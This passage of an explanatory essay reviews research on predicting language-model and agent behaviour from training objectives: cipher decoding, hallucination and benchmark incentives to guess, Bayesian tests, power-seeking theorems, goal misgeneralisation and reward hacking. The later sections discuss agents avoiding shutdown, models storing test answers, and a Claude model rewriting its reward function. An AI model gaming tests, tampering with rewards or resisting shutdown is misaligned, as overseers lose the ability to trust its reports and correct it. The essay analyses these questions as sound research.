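| Forming a word from initial letters | 76% | 67% |

The derivation also predicts which wrong answers a model will give. When the researchers changed one word of a news sentence to an unlikely word with a similar spelling, both models produced the more likely word more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own". With rot-10, a cipher GPT-4 could hardly decode, one answer was the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. Bayes' rule gives this kind of result when the evidence is nearly useless, because the answer then depends almost entirely on the prior.

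Rot-13 also allows an unusually well-controlled comparison of inputs and outputs. Encoding and decoding are the same operation, because two shifts of 13 places bring every letter back to where it started. Yet on the news sentences GPT-4 was right 51 per cent of the time when decoding and 21 per cent when encoding. Decoding turns an unlikely string into a likely one and encoding does the reverse, so the probability of the output seems to matter more than that of the input. McCoy and colleagues had predicted this, because output probability matters whenever a model is uncertain about the answer. Input probability had less effect, making a significant difference to GPT-4's encoding in rot-13 but not to its reversal of words, its Pig Latin or its acronyms.

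### Common and rare tasks

GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of messages with a shift of one letter and 76 per cent with a shift of three, but only 2 per cent with a shift of two. A shift of two is no harder than a shift of three, but people who write about ciphers often use three because Julius Caesar did. GPT-4 decoded less than 3 per cent of messages with every other shift except rot-13, which online forums use to hide spoilers. Rot-13 was the most common shift in the researchers' sample of web text, yet GPT-4 was most accurate with a shift of one. The researchers suggest that this mismatch may have arisen because GPT-4's training data differed from their sample.

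Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4's sorting accuracy was 80 per cent for the first and 32 per cent for the second. Sorting numbers provides a control, because ascending and descending order are about equally common. GPT-4's accuracy was 82 per cent for ascending order and 80 per cent for descending order, so sorting backwards is not hard in itself.

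Task frequency makes a network depart from its target. A perfect predictor of Internet text would decode a message with a shift of two whenever one came up. But such messages are so rare that failing on them adds almost nothing to the average loss, just as the network that misjudged Nora could still have a nearly perfect average. In this case, the objective explains where a network is likely to fall short of its target.

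McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder than others for language models, not that the models can't do the harder ones. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped…* (2024), found the predicted effects in Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 as well.

### Whether the effects persist in reasoning models

OpenAI's o1 was a harder test of this explanation, because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to work through problems before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning…* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), o1's accuracy on a shift cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely outputs to 92 per cent for the most likely. It also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

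The effect of task frequency had mostly disappeared in o1. The model scored 100 per cent when forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9 per cent when using second letters, a much rarer task. But it used far more tokens for second letters, so the rare task still seems to have been harder. When the researchers made sorting more difficult by using only words that began with "i", o1 again did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse.

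McCoy and colleagues say that these results fit their approach, since training for reasoning should improve performance while training on text should still leave traces. That is reasonable, but the results support the approach less strongly than the success of the original predictions did. Because the two objectives have opposite effects, almost any mixture of improvement and remaining traces would have fitted.

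Language models could still struggle with unfamiliar tasks in 2026. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same 80 programming problems in different languages. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, so the problems themselves weren't too hard. In Befunge-98, the most tractable of the obscure languages, the best score was 11.2 per cent. But Befunge programs run in several directions across a two-dimensional grid, so the language may be difficult to write in as well as rare. Comparing shift ciphers isolates the effect of frequency better, because a shift of two letters is inherently no harder than a shift of three.

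*Strategy-Induct* (2026) also tested models on ciphers, using a method that writes general instructions for a task. The instructions helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because they explained how to continue from one end of the alphabet to the other. This suggests that the models could carry out the steps but did not reliably choose them without help. Most of the models, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, were from 2024 or early 2025. Neither experiment varied the probability of the answer within one task, so it is still unclear whether newer models have the output effect found in o1.

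### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays differ from ciphers because no rule gives a person's birthday from their name. In McCoy and colleagues' test, GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99 per cent of the most frequently mentioned public figures and 23 per cent of the least frequently mentioned. Its wrong answers could still be plausible dates, and researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

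Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain them by linking the generation of statements to their classification. Suppose half of a test consists of valid statements from the training distribution and half of false ones chosen at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier by accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible false statements. If *V* is the number of valid ones, then

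rate of generating errors ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − *V*/*E* − δ

Here δ is the difference between the probability of drawing a statement above the cutoff from the model's output and the probability of drawing one from the training distribution.

The bound follows from adding up the classifier's two kinds of mistake. Each false statement it accepts has a probability above the cutoff of 1/*E*, so the share of false statements it accepts is no larger than the total probability the model assigns to those accepted statements. The share of valid statements it rejects is within δ of the total probability the model assigns to statements at or below the cutoff. At most *V*/*E* of that probability belongs to valid statements, and the rest belongs to false ones. The two shares add up to twice the misclassification rate, because each half of the test counts equally.

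For example, a model that has never seen someone's birthday might give each of 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 false dates, so the cutoff is 1/364, and each date's probability of 1/365 falls below it. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the correct one, and is wrong on half of the test. Since δ is zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent, which is also how often a random date would be wrong.

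A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be close to 1 if the training text normally stated the date. Minimising log loss works against a large δ, because whenever δ isn't zero, scaling the probabilities above the cutoff up or down would lower the loss. The result therefore applies to base models, which have been through only pretraining, the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination isn't inevitable for every system, since a program could answer from a database and otherwise say "I don't know".

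For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" connects the error rate to the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. Suppose 200,000 of a million birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears only once. An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing then predicts that about one new statement in five would concern someone who isn't in the data. The model has no information about those people's birthdays, so it should get about 20 per cent of new cases wrong.

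The theorem also subtracts terms for chance variation. Even if δ is zero, it guarantees an error rate of only 7.7 per cent with a million statements and 18 per cent with 100 million. The decline in GPT-4's accuracy on birthdays is in the direction the theorem predicts. It is only a rough test, because McCoy and colleagues counted how often a name appeared rather than how often the birthday did, and GPT-4 was no longer a base model.

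*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of this theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, has no independent notion of truth, because a fact is whatever the source of the documents could produce. Under that version, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it made a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 version partly avoids this problem because it allows valid statements that never appear in the training data, though it requires that data to contain no errors.

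### When guessing pays

A model's lack of knowledge explains why its guess is wrong, but not why it guesses at all. Kalai and colleagues blame the grading of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the rest. Another answers the same 60 correctly but guesses on the other 40, with a one-in-four chance of being right each time. At one point per correct answer, the second model's expected score is 70 and the first model's is 60, even though the second gives about 30 wrong answers. If the test deducted 3 points for each wrong answer, the second model's expected score would be −20.

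Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions for each question should state a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer would earn 1 point, abstaining would earn 0 and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty is 3. A model that is 60 per cent sure can then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. (The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two thirds.)

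| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, answering has a positive expected score whenever a model's confidence in its answer is above zero. This is still true when the model can search the web or reason at length, so Kalai and colleagues don't expect either ability to remove the incentive to guess.

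The arithmetic is sound, but the claim about real models holds only if developers train or select them for scores on such benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues show that the incentive exists. They did not train models under different grading rules to measure how much it contributes to hallucination. They also acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, since a biography can contain one false detail or twenty.

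Later evidence suggests that reasoning effort also affects errors. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) had GPT-5.5 produce 20 scholarly references for each of 1,000 papers at both low and high reasoning effort. More of the references could be verified at high effort. This is consistent with the theory, since reasoning may give a model better answers to choose from. But the quota of 20 references left GPT-5.5 little room to abstain, so the experiment can't show whether it would abstain when it should.

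A threshold is useful only if a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) measured this as the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 would mean that confidence was useless. GPT-5 scored 0.919 and the smaller GPT-5-nano scored 0.644. But GPT-5 got only about six of the 108 questions wrong, so its score is imprecise. Even a high score doesn't ensure that a particular threshold will work. A model that was 99 per cent confident when right and 90 per cent confident when wrong would score a perfect 1, but would answer every question at a threshold of 75 per cent.

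### A test that needs no prior

Earlier tests compared language models' predictions for coin flips with those of a particular prior, which nobody could be sure was the right one. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, instead tested a condition that holds for any prior. It applies to exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information. Given the same observed flips, a Bayesian predictor must give heads the same probability on the next flip as on any later one:

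P(flip *n* + 1 is heads | first *n* flips) = P(flip *n* + *k* is heads | first *n* flips)

Under the martingale property, a model's current prediction for a later coin flip equals the average of its predictions after it generates the flips in between. To check this, a researcher has the model generate those flips, records its prediction for the later flip, and averages the predictions over many repetitions. For example, after six heads in ten flips, a predictor with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 7/12. This rises to 8/13 if the next flip is heads and falls to 7/13 if it is tails. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 7/12 × 8/13 + 5/12 × 7/13 = 7/12.

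A predictor might instead start at 0.60, rise to 0.70 after heads and stay at 0.60 after tails. Its average prediction for the following flip would be 0.66. It would have become more confident of heads without any new data, which no prior can justify. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

Falck and colleagues gave Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models 50 flips from coins with biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. When the models generated 25 more flips, most results stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, although GPT-4's did not for two of the coins. When the models generated 100 more flips, results fell outside that range more often. Most models also failed when given numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed when given written records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. They conclude that in-context learning in these models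 is not Bayesian.

Failures over long sequences are weaker evidence than they may seem. If a model had a 0.5 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, it would go wrong at least once in 12 per cent of 25-flip sequences and 39 per cent of 100-flip sequences. Falck and colleagues make this point, so they kept their sequences short and removed outliers.

Pretraining also sets a different target from the one tested. Ordinary text is not exchangeable. When people make up coin flips, for instance, they tend to switch between heads and tails too often. The best predictor of Internet text would allow for a person having invented the sequence, and could then violate the martingale property while following Bayes' rule exactly. The test therefore shows that the models do not treat the data as exchangeable, but not that they depart from the best prediction of text.

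*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) shows that a network designed to ignore the order of its examples can still violate the martingale property. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) acknowledges that language models are only approximately Bayesian, and aims to bring them closer by reordering the examples and discarding generated data that break the rules of Bayesian inference.

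Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, also accept the violations but ask how much they increase log loss. If the target probability is 0.7, and a model predicts 0.6 for one order of the examples and 0.8 for another, its average loss is about 0.036 bits above the minimum. Averaging the two predictions gives 0.7 and removes this excess, so in this case all of the excess comes from sensitivity to order.

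After 256 coin flips, Chlon and colleagues measured an excess loss of 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version. They had mixed 1 per cent of uniform guessing into the predictions to prevent extreme losses. Both excess losses are small, but the 7-billion model's is about seven times the 0.0028 bits that the exact uniform-prior predictor lost at the same length in Feder and Urbanke's test because it was not given the coin's bias.

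After so many flips, copying the observed frequency is also almost optimal, so these figures are weak evidence about whether the models update like a Bayesian. With shorter prompts, which are more informative, Chlon and colleagues found that the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies.

Whether a low average loss is good enough depends on the use. Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has outcomes for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the predictions drift as the model generates patients, the company could stop or continue the trial for no good reason. Chlon and colleagues' result is reassuring when the model predicts the next patient from real ones, but not when it generates a long series of patients.

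### Which stage of training an error comes from

Training on example answers, human preferences or rewards after pretraining changes the target. Suppose a base model answers some kind of question half the time and abstains half the time, and assigns its answers a 60 per cent probability of being correct. Further training uses a reward with a KL penalty of weight β. Its target multiplies each starting probability by exp(average reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Let correct answers score 1 point and abstentions 0. With β = 0.5 and the same base model, the new target answers 77 per cent of the time if wrong answers score 0, but 23 per cent of the time if they lose 3 points.

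The most direct way to find which stage of training causes an error is to test the same model before and after the later stage. OpenAI did this with GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, and Kalai and colleagues reproduce the results. After pretraining, GPT-4's confidence closely matched how often it was right, but the match was much worse after reinforcement learning. The later stage therefore caused the loss of calibration, although the comparison doesn't show which part of that stage was responsible.

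Comparisons between different models are less reliable. The largest GPT-3 model passed more of Falck and colleagues' coin tests than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may be the cause. But the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't establish this.

When the base model isn't available, researchers can vary the factors that each training stage makes important. If errors become more common as facts or answers become rarer in text, pretraining probably contributes to them. Changing the stated penalty for mistakes can help test whether later training also contributes. Suppose a model makes up a birthday when no penalty is stated but abstains when a wrong answer loses 9 points. It must have had some indication that its answer was unreliable. Gaps in the pretraining data would then explain why the answer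 was wrong, and the incentives of later training might explain why the model answered at all.

Some errors occur because a model is poorly suited to a task, rather than because of incentives or missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues infer that V3 was poorly suited to the task, probably in part because it receives words as chunks such as "EEP" instead of single letters. They assume the two models had similar training data. If so, a lack of data can't explain V3's mistake.

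McCoy and colleagues could not determine which process caused o1's remaining preference for likely answers. The preference might arise as o1 writes each step of its reasoning, as in earlier language models. It might also arise if o1 compares several lines of reasoning and favours those that end in a likely answer. Reading the reasoning could help distinguish these possibilities, but OpenAI showed users only its length in tokens.

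## Predicting how reward-trained agents behave

The target for an agent trained by reward is the optimal policy. For the first section's navigation agent without a camera, that policy is to always take the 25-minute side road. If the agent tries both roads often enough in training, it will settle on the side road, so the target predicts its behaviour well.

Predicting an agent's behaviour from its reward is harder when nobody knows what the reward will be, as with agents not yet built. Some researchers argue that part of these agents' behaviour is still predictable, because most rewards favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

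### Why most rewards favour more options

Suppose an agent stands between two doors. The left door leads to outcome A, and the right door leads to a hall where it can choose B, C or D. The agent stays in whichever outcome it reaches, and only the reward for that outcome counts. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest one. The right door is therefore optimal with probability 3/4.

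Turner, Smith and colleagues proved general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They define the power of a state as roughly the best future reward the agent could obtain from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have. If each reward in the example is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the hall has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws, and A has a power of 0.5.

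The theorems compare a reward function with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states, and they don't require rewards to be independent. Suppose A, B, C and D have rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0. Of the 24 ways to arrange these numbers, 6 put the 10 at A and 18 put it at B, C or D, behind the right door. The counts are the same for any four different numbers. In general, if the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, and the agent can't reach them in other ways, the first action is optimal for at least as many permutations as the second.

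Suppose an agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, can never leave a shutdown state once it enters, and could settle in several other states instead. Most permutations of its reward function then make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but varying the reward. If a ghost is on the left, going left leads to a single "game over" screen, while other directions allow thousands of possible futures. The result concerns where an agent ends up, so it doesn't imply that a robot would avoid crossing a particular spot on its way elsewhere.

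An action that gives an agent more power isn't always optimal for more reward functions. Suppose ten reward functions are equally likely. Under nine of them, a cautious action earns 1 and a bold one earns 0. Under the tenth, the cautious action earns 0 and the bold one earns 100. The bold action has an average value of 10, compared with 0.9 for the cautious one, but it is optimal under only one of the ten reward functions. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where seeking power is also suboptimal for most reward functions.

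The theorems also assume a finite number of states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and an optimal policy. The copies of the options must match exactly, which irregular randomness in the environment can prevent. Counting permutations equally doesn't measure which rewards developers are likely to choose. A developer who wants the agent to reach A can give A the highest reward, and the optimal agent will then go left every time. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

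### Agents that are not optimal

An agent in a complicated environment is unlikely to reach the optimal policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument requires only a retargetable procedure, not optimality. A procedure is retargetable if changing its parameters can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The parameters are often rewards, and the procedure can be a single calculation or a whole training run.

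For example, an agent might choose each outcome with probability proportional to exp(reward). If the rewards for A, B, C and D are 2, 1, 0 and 0, it chooses A 61 per cent of the time. Swapping A's reward with B's reduces this to 22 per cent, and swapping it with C's or D's reduces it to 8 per cent. These rewards can be arranged in 12 distinct ways, and the agent favours A in 3 of them and the other outcomes in 9. The ratio is still three to one, although this agent often fails to choose the outcome with the highest reward.

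Turner and Tadepalli prove that if *n* different changes can each redirect the procedure, and no two ever produce the same parameters, then at least *n* times as many parameter settings favour the larger set of outcomes as favour the smaller one. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that chooses the same outcome whatever the rewards are.

Applying the theorem requires knowing what the rewards are attached to. Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can begin with any of five actions. Suppose the player will die unless it first climbs down a ladder. If the rewards are for the first action, most reward functions favour death, because four of the five actions lead to it. If the rewards are for where the player eventually ends up, most favour climbing down, because the player can reach far more outcomes by surviving. The argument therefore gives opposite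 predictions depending on whether the agent chooses between actions or between their distant consequences.

The agent's abilities matter too. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to leave the first room of the game, so rewards in other rooms couldn't affect what it learned. An algorithm that explores further can find a sword outside, so swapping the key and sword rewards can lead it to leave the room. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, and they speculate that such methods will eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world for most settings of the reward. Whether actual agents would do so depends on which settings people use and what the agents learn from them.

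### Goals that fit the training rewards

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) discusses an agent that was rewarded for reaching the coin in CoinRun, a video game. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation.

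The optimal policy for the reward goes to the coin wherever it is. But on the training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end earn the same reward, so the objective doesn't determine which behaviour the agent learns. Similarly, the solution reached by the two-weight model described earlier depended on its starting weights. In CoinRun, the agent's inductive bias must have determined which behaviour it learned, perhaps because running in one direction is easier to learn than finding a coin.

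The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes two similar cases. One agent learned to open chests with keys but also came to value the keys, and in places with many keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, trained where trees were plentiful, learned to cut them down as fast as possible, which destroyed the forest in new environments.

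Krakovna and Kramar extend the power-seeking theorems using the idea that several goals can fit the same training. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, in the form of rewards for states, chosen at random from all the goals for which its training behaviour is optimal. They then put the agent in a new situation from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. Since the rewards for the new states never affected training, they can be permuted in any way and the goal will still fit.

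In the new situation, the agent can shut down or carry on. Shutdown gives its reward only once, while the agent can revisit some other states indefinitely. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for one of those states produces a goal that favours carrying on. With *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals favour carrying on, or at least nine in ten if there are nine.

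This works only if the agent discounts future rewards slowly enough. Suppose it takes three steps to reach a state where the agent can then stay, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ. The state's reward then counts γ²/(1 − γ) times, while the reward for shutting down on the first step counts once. This multiplier is 0.5 when γ is 0.5 and 8.1 when γ is 0.9. The swap is certain to work only when the multiplier is above 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.62.

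Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. This assumption matters a great deal. The navigation agent, for example, loses points on every journey, so if it could shut down for a reward of zero, it would choose that over a journey with a reward of −25.

The assumption of a random goal is the hardest to accept. If the CoinRun agent had assigned random rewards to unfamiliar states, it could have headed for almost any point on the new levels. It ran to the end because it carried over a pattern from training. Predicting this requires knowing which patterns the network tends to carry over, which can't be learned from a count of compatible goals. Krakovna and Kramar list random selection among the assumptions they would like future work to relax.

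### From most goals to one agent

Power-seeking theorems are often used to support instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with many different goals will find the same intermediate goals useful. Thorstad argues that fears of catastrophe require a much stronger claim, that agents would pursue power so strongly that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Money is useful for most human goals, but few people rob banks, because they also care about other things. Turner and colleagues define power as just the ability to achieve goals, so an agent that wanted to save the whales could seek it too.

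Thorstad also objects to the counting. Suppose we replace outcome A with Dreamland, his name for a set of ten harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. There are now 13 final outcomes and the left door leads to ten of them, so it is optimal for 77 per cent of permutations. If such counts predict behaviour, developers could make agents retire by giving them a large enough Dreamland.

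An intelligent agent would presumably see that the ten states are practically the same and value them equally, in which case it makes no sense to permute their rewards separately. The same objection applies to the thousands of futures in Pac-Man. If an agent cares only about whether Pac-Man survives, it has two outcomes to compare, and swapping their rewards gives one goal that favours survival and one that favours death. The finding that a large majority of goals favour survival depends on assuming that the agent distinguishes between the many ways of surviving.

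Thorstad also objects that permutations provide little information about any particular agent. A person might value helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these values to the four actions, 18 make one of the crimes the best option. Adding more possible crimes would raise this proportion, but it would hardly make the person more likely to commit one, because upbringing doesn't assign values to outcomes at random. Training doesn't assign them at random either.

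Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes the related objection that a theorem that assumes almost nothing about how developers choose rewards can show at most that developers need to use some judgement. He also doubts that an agent clever enough to disempower humanity would be too simple to understand why it shouldn't.

These objections defeat the inference from "most reward functions" to "most agents". They don't show that developers will give agents the goals they intend, since the CoinRun agent was trained on the intended reward and still learned a different goal. Thorstad replies that such failures become less likely as models train on a wider range of situations. He asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests, and it explained why that would be a mistake. But a model that can explain why a strategy is bad may still use it, so its answer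 is weak evidence about what it would do after training on a reward.

The theorems may be more useful in extreme situations. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power. For example, a lorry is more useful for some goals and a boat for others. It also argues that instrumental convergence is likely to predict behaviour better when an agent has the chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would help with almost any goal.

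### Whether the optimum is worth studying

Alexander Turner, the lead author of the original theorems, has come to share some of these doubts. In his doctoral thesis (Turner, 2022), he concluded that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction. He later called it a mistake to focus on optimal policies at all. He still thinks the theorems offer interesting insight into agents that plan to achieve their own goals, but not into policies that are optimal for a training reward.

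The critic who persuaded him argued that an optimal policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need unlimited computation, so it might have little in common with the behaviour of an agent that is intelligent but not optimal. One can also make useful predictions about a StarCraft-playing program without knowing the best possible way to play.

Turner's original defence was that knowing what is best helps rule out some behaviour. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves, but can be sure the grandmaster won't allow checkmate in two. Similarly, if we can see that shutdown would prevent an agent from achieving its goal, a more intelligent agent with that goal should see it too.

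This defence works when the better option is easy to find. An agent that wants outcome C only has to notice that the right door leads there. But an agent might be far from finding a plan to gather resources over many years, even if that plan would be optimal. In both cases, we also have to know that the agent has the goal in question, which we may not be able to infer from its training reward.

### Whether agents pursue the reward

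In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that agents trained by reward will probably not make reward their main goal. He defines an agent that pursues reward as one that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. An agent without this preference could still earn almost the highest possible reward in training.

The argument depends on how training uses the reward. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment. In the simplest version,

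change in weights = step size × reward × slope of the log probability of the action taken

A high reward makes the action that led to it more probable in similar situations. The reward sets the size of the change, but the formula for this change does not require the agent to represent the reward or want it.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 point for putting rubbish in a bin, and a button on the wall would give it 1,000 points. The optimal policy is to press the button. But if the robot presses it only once in a million attempts, it has only about a 1 per cent chance of doing so in 10,000 attempts. If it never does, the 1,000 points don't affect its training, and it just gets better at putting rubbish in the bin. The theorems that guarantee an optimal policy require an agent to try every action often enough, and the essay points out that an agent that did this in the real world would soon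 destroy itself.

If the robot did press the button by chance, the reward in that update would be 1,000 times as large, and the robot might well press it again. The essay therefore recommends keeping the button out of reach at first. Turner expects the robot to leave the button alone once it has learned to value clean rooms and can foresee the button's effects, because pressing it would change the robot's values and leave more rubbish on the floor. This prediction is more speculative, since it assumes that the robot will have stable values and want to protect them.

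One objection is that training selects policies with a high reward, so it should favour policies that aim for reward. The essay argues that training selects just as strongly for aiming at anything that always accompanies the reward. If an agent is rewarded for reaching a destination, and that destination is the only red object in every training environment, an agent that seeks red objects will earn as much reward as one that seeks reward. Evolution likewise selected humans for reproductive success, but having as many descendants as possible isn't most people's main aim.

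One reply below the essay agrees that learned policies are probably not purely optimising anything, but points out that researchers normally use gradient descent to find policies that earn a lot of reward. This is a good reason to expect high reward in training, but different goals could have earned that reward, and we can't infer from it which of them the agent will pursue elsewhere.

The essay's argument is much weaker for agents that plan. Suppose the robot learns to predict the reward from each possible plan and then carries out the plan with the highest predicted reward. If it correctly predicts 1,000 points for pressing the button, it will press the button even if it has never done so before. Such an agent does use reward as its goal, to the extent that its predictions are accurate. Turner added a note in 2023 clarifying that the essay was about methods without this kind of planning.

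Language models are another difficult case, because they learn about reward from text before anyone trains them with it. In the essay, Turner says he had not yet analysed this case. He has since withdrawn one of his arguments, that an agent would form other goals before it knew enough about reward to seek it. A language model may already associate advanced AI with reward-seeking, and training could strengthen that association. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

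### What reward hacking shows

Many people have taken reward hacking by language models, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers didn't intend, as evidence against Turner's essay. For example, a model asked to write a program may instead store the correct answers to the program's tests. Turner reports that recent models often take such shortcuts, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, was the worst he had used in this respect.

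The optimal policy is a good guide to when an agent will exploit a flawed reward. Suppose a model earns 1 point when its program passes a set of tests. If an honest program passes 70 per cent of the time and one that stores the answers always passes, their expected rewards are 0.7 and 1. A model that discovers this trick in training should come to use it more and more, although a KL penalty would limit how far it moves from its original behaviour. Thorstad gives an older example, in which an agent lost reward for every dry tomato plant it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering the plants. In both examples, the agent does what the reward favours, and the developers' mistake was to reward something other than what they wanted.

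Turner answers that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. A model may find an unintended way to do well on a task, or it may try to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by changing the program that calculates it. His essay was about the second kind, and he says almost all observed cases are the first kind. A model that stores test answers may be pursuing reward, but it may also just have learned to make tests pass.

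| What the model pursues | When it can store the answers | When it can earn more by editing its score |
|---|---|---|
| A program that works | Writes the program | Leaves the score alone |
| Passing the tests | Stores the answers | Leaves the score alone |
| A high reward | Stores the answers | Edits the score |

Stored answers therefore rule out the first goal but don't show which of the other two the model has. To find out, an experiment has to put the model in a situation where passing the tests and getting the reward require different actions.

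Researchers at Anthropic trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that it could exploit in increasingly serious ways. They then tested it on a task it had not been trained on, where it could rewrite its own reward function. It did so in far fewer than 1 per cent of trials. Turner regards this as support for his prediction. The result counts against a general drive to increase the reward, since the model had the opportunity in every trial. But the model might also have refrained because it had learned that tampering was wrong, or because it didn't notice the opportunity. The few trials in which it did tamper show that training on milder exploits can occasionally lead to tampering.

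The experiment tests only for tampering. A model could also pursue reward by choosing whatever it expects to score best, without touching the program that calculates the reward, and Turner acknowledges that nobody knows how to test for this reliably. Reading the model's reasoning doesn't settle the question. If the model writes that an answer will get a higher reward, it might be pursuing reward for its own sake, using the word "reward" loosely, imitating what it has read about AI, or treating reward as a means to something else.

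A probe could read the expected reward from activations that don't affect the model's choice, so probing alone wouldn't show whether the model uses expected reward to choose. Researchers would also need to intervene. They could change the represented reward while keeping the task the same, then check whether the choice changed with it.

Turner has also said what result would prove him wrong. After ordinary reward training, a model that could either get the reward or complete the task, but not both, would have to choose the reward more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks. It would also have to interfere with the reward signal itself. Even very frequent cheating on tests would not refute him. This follows from the definition in his original essay, but it makes his prediction easy to misread.

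### Predictions in training and beyond it

Suppose the navigation agent has learned to take the side road, and then repairs cut the journey time on the main road to 10 minutes every day. The optimal policy changes immediately, but an agent with fixed weights keeps taking the side road. In training, "take the side road" and "take the faster road on average" earned the same reward. Further training will change the agent's behaviour only if it sometimes tries the main road.

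The optimal policy therefore predicts an agent's behavior most reliably when the situation resembles training, the agent has tried the relevant actions, and training has had time to reinforce the better ones. The stored test answers and the bucket both meet these conditions. An agent may not follow the optimal policy even in its training environment. In Montezuma's Revenge, the best policy for the ordinary score collects treasure throughout the temple, but DQN never left the first room.

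Predicting how an agent will behave in a new situation requires a claim about what it has learned to pursue. To predict that an agent will resist shutdown, for instance, one would have to argue that its goal concerns what happens after shutdown, that it values some of those outcomes more than being off, and that it can see how to reach them. A theorem about most reward functions can't establish these claims, but it can show what would follow if they were true.

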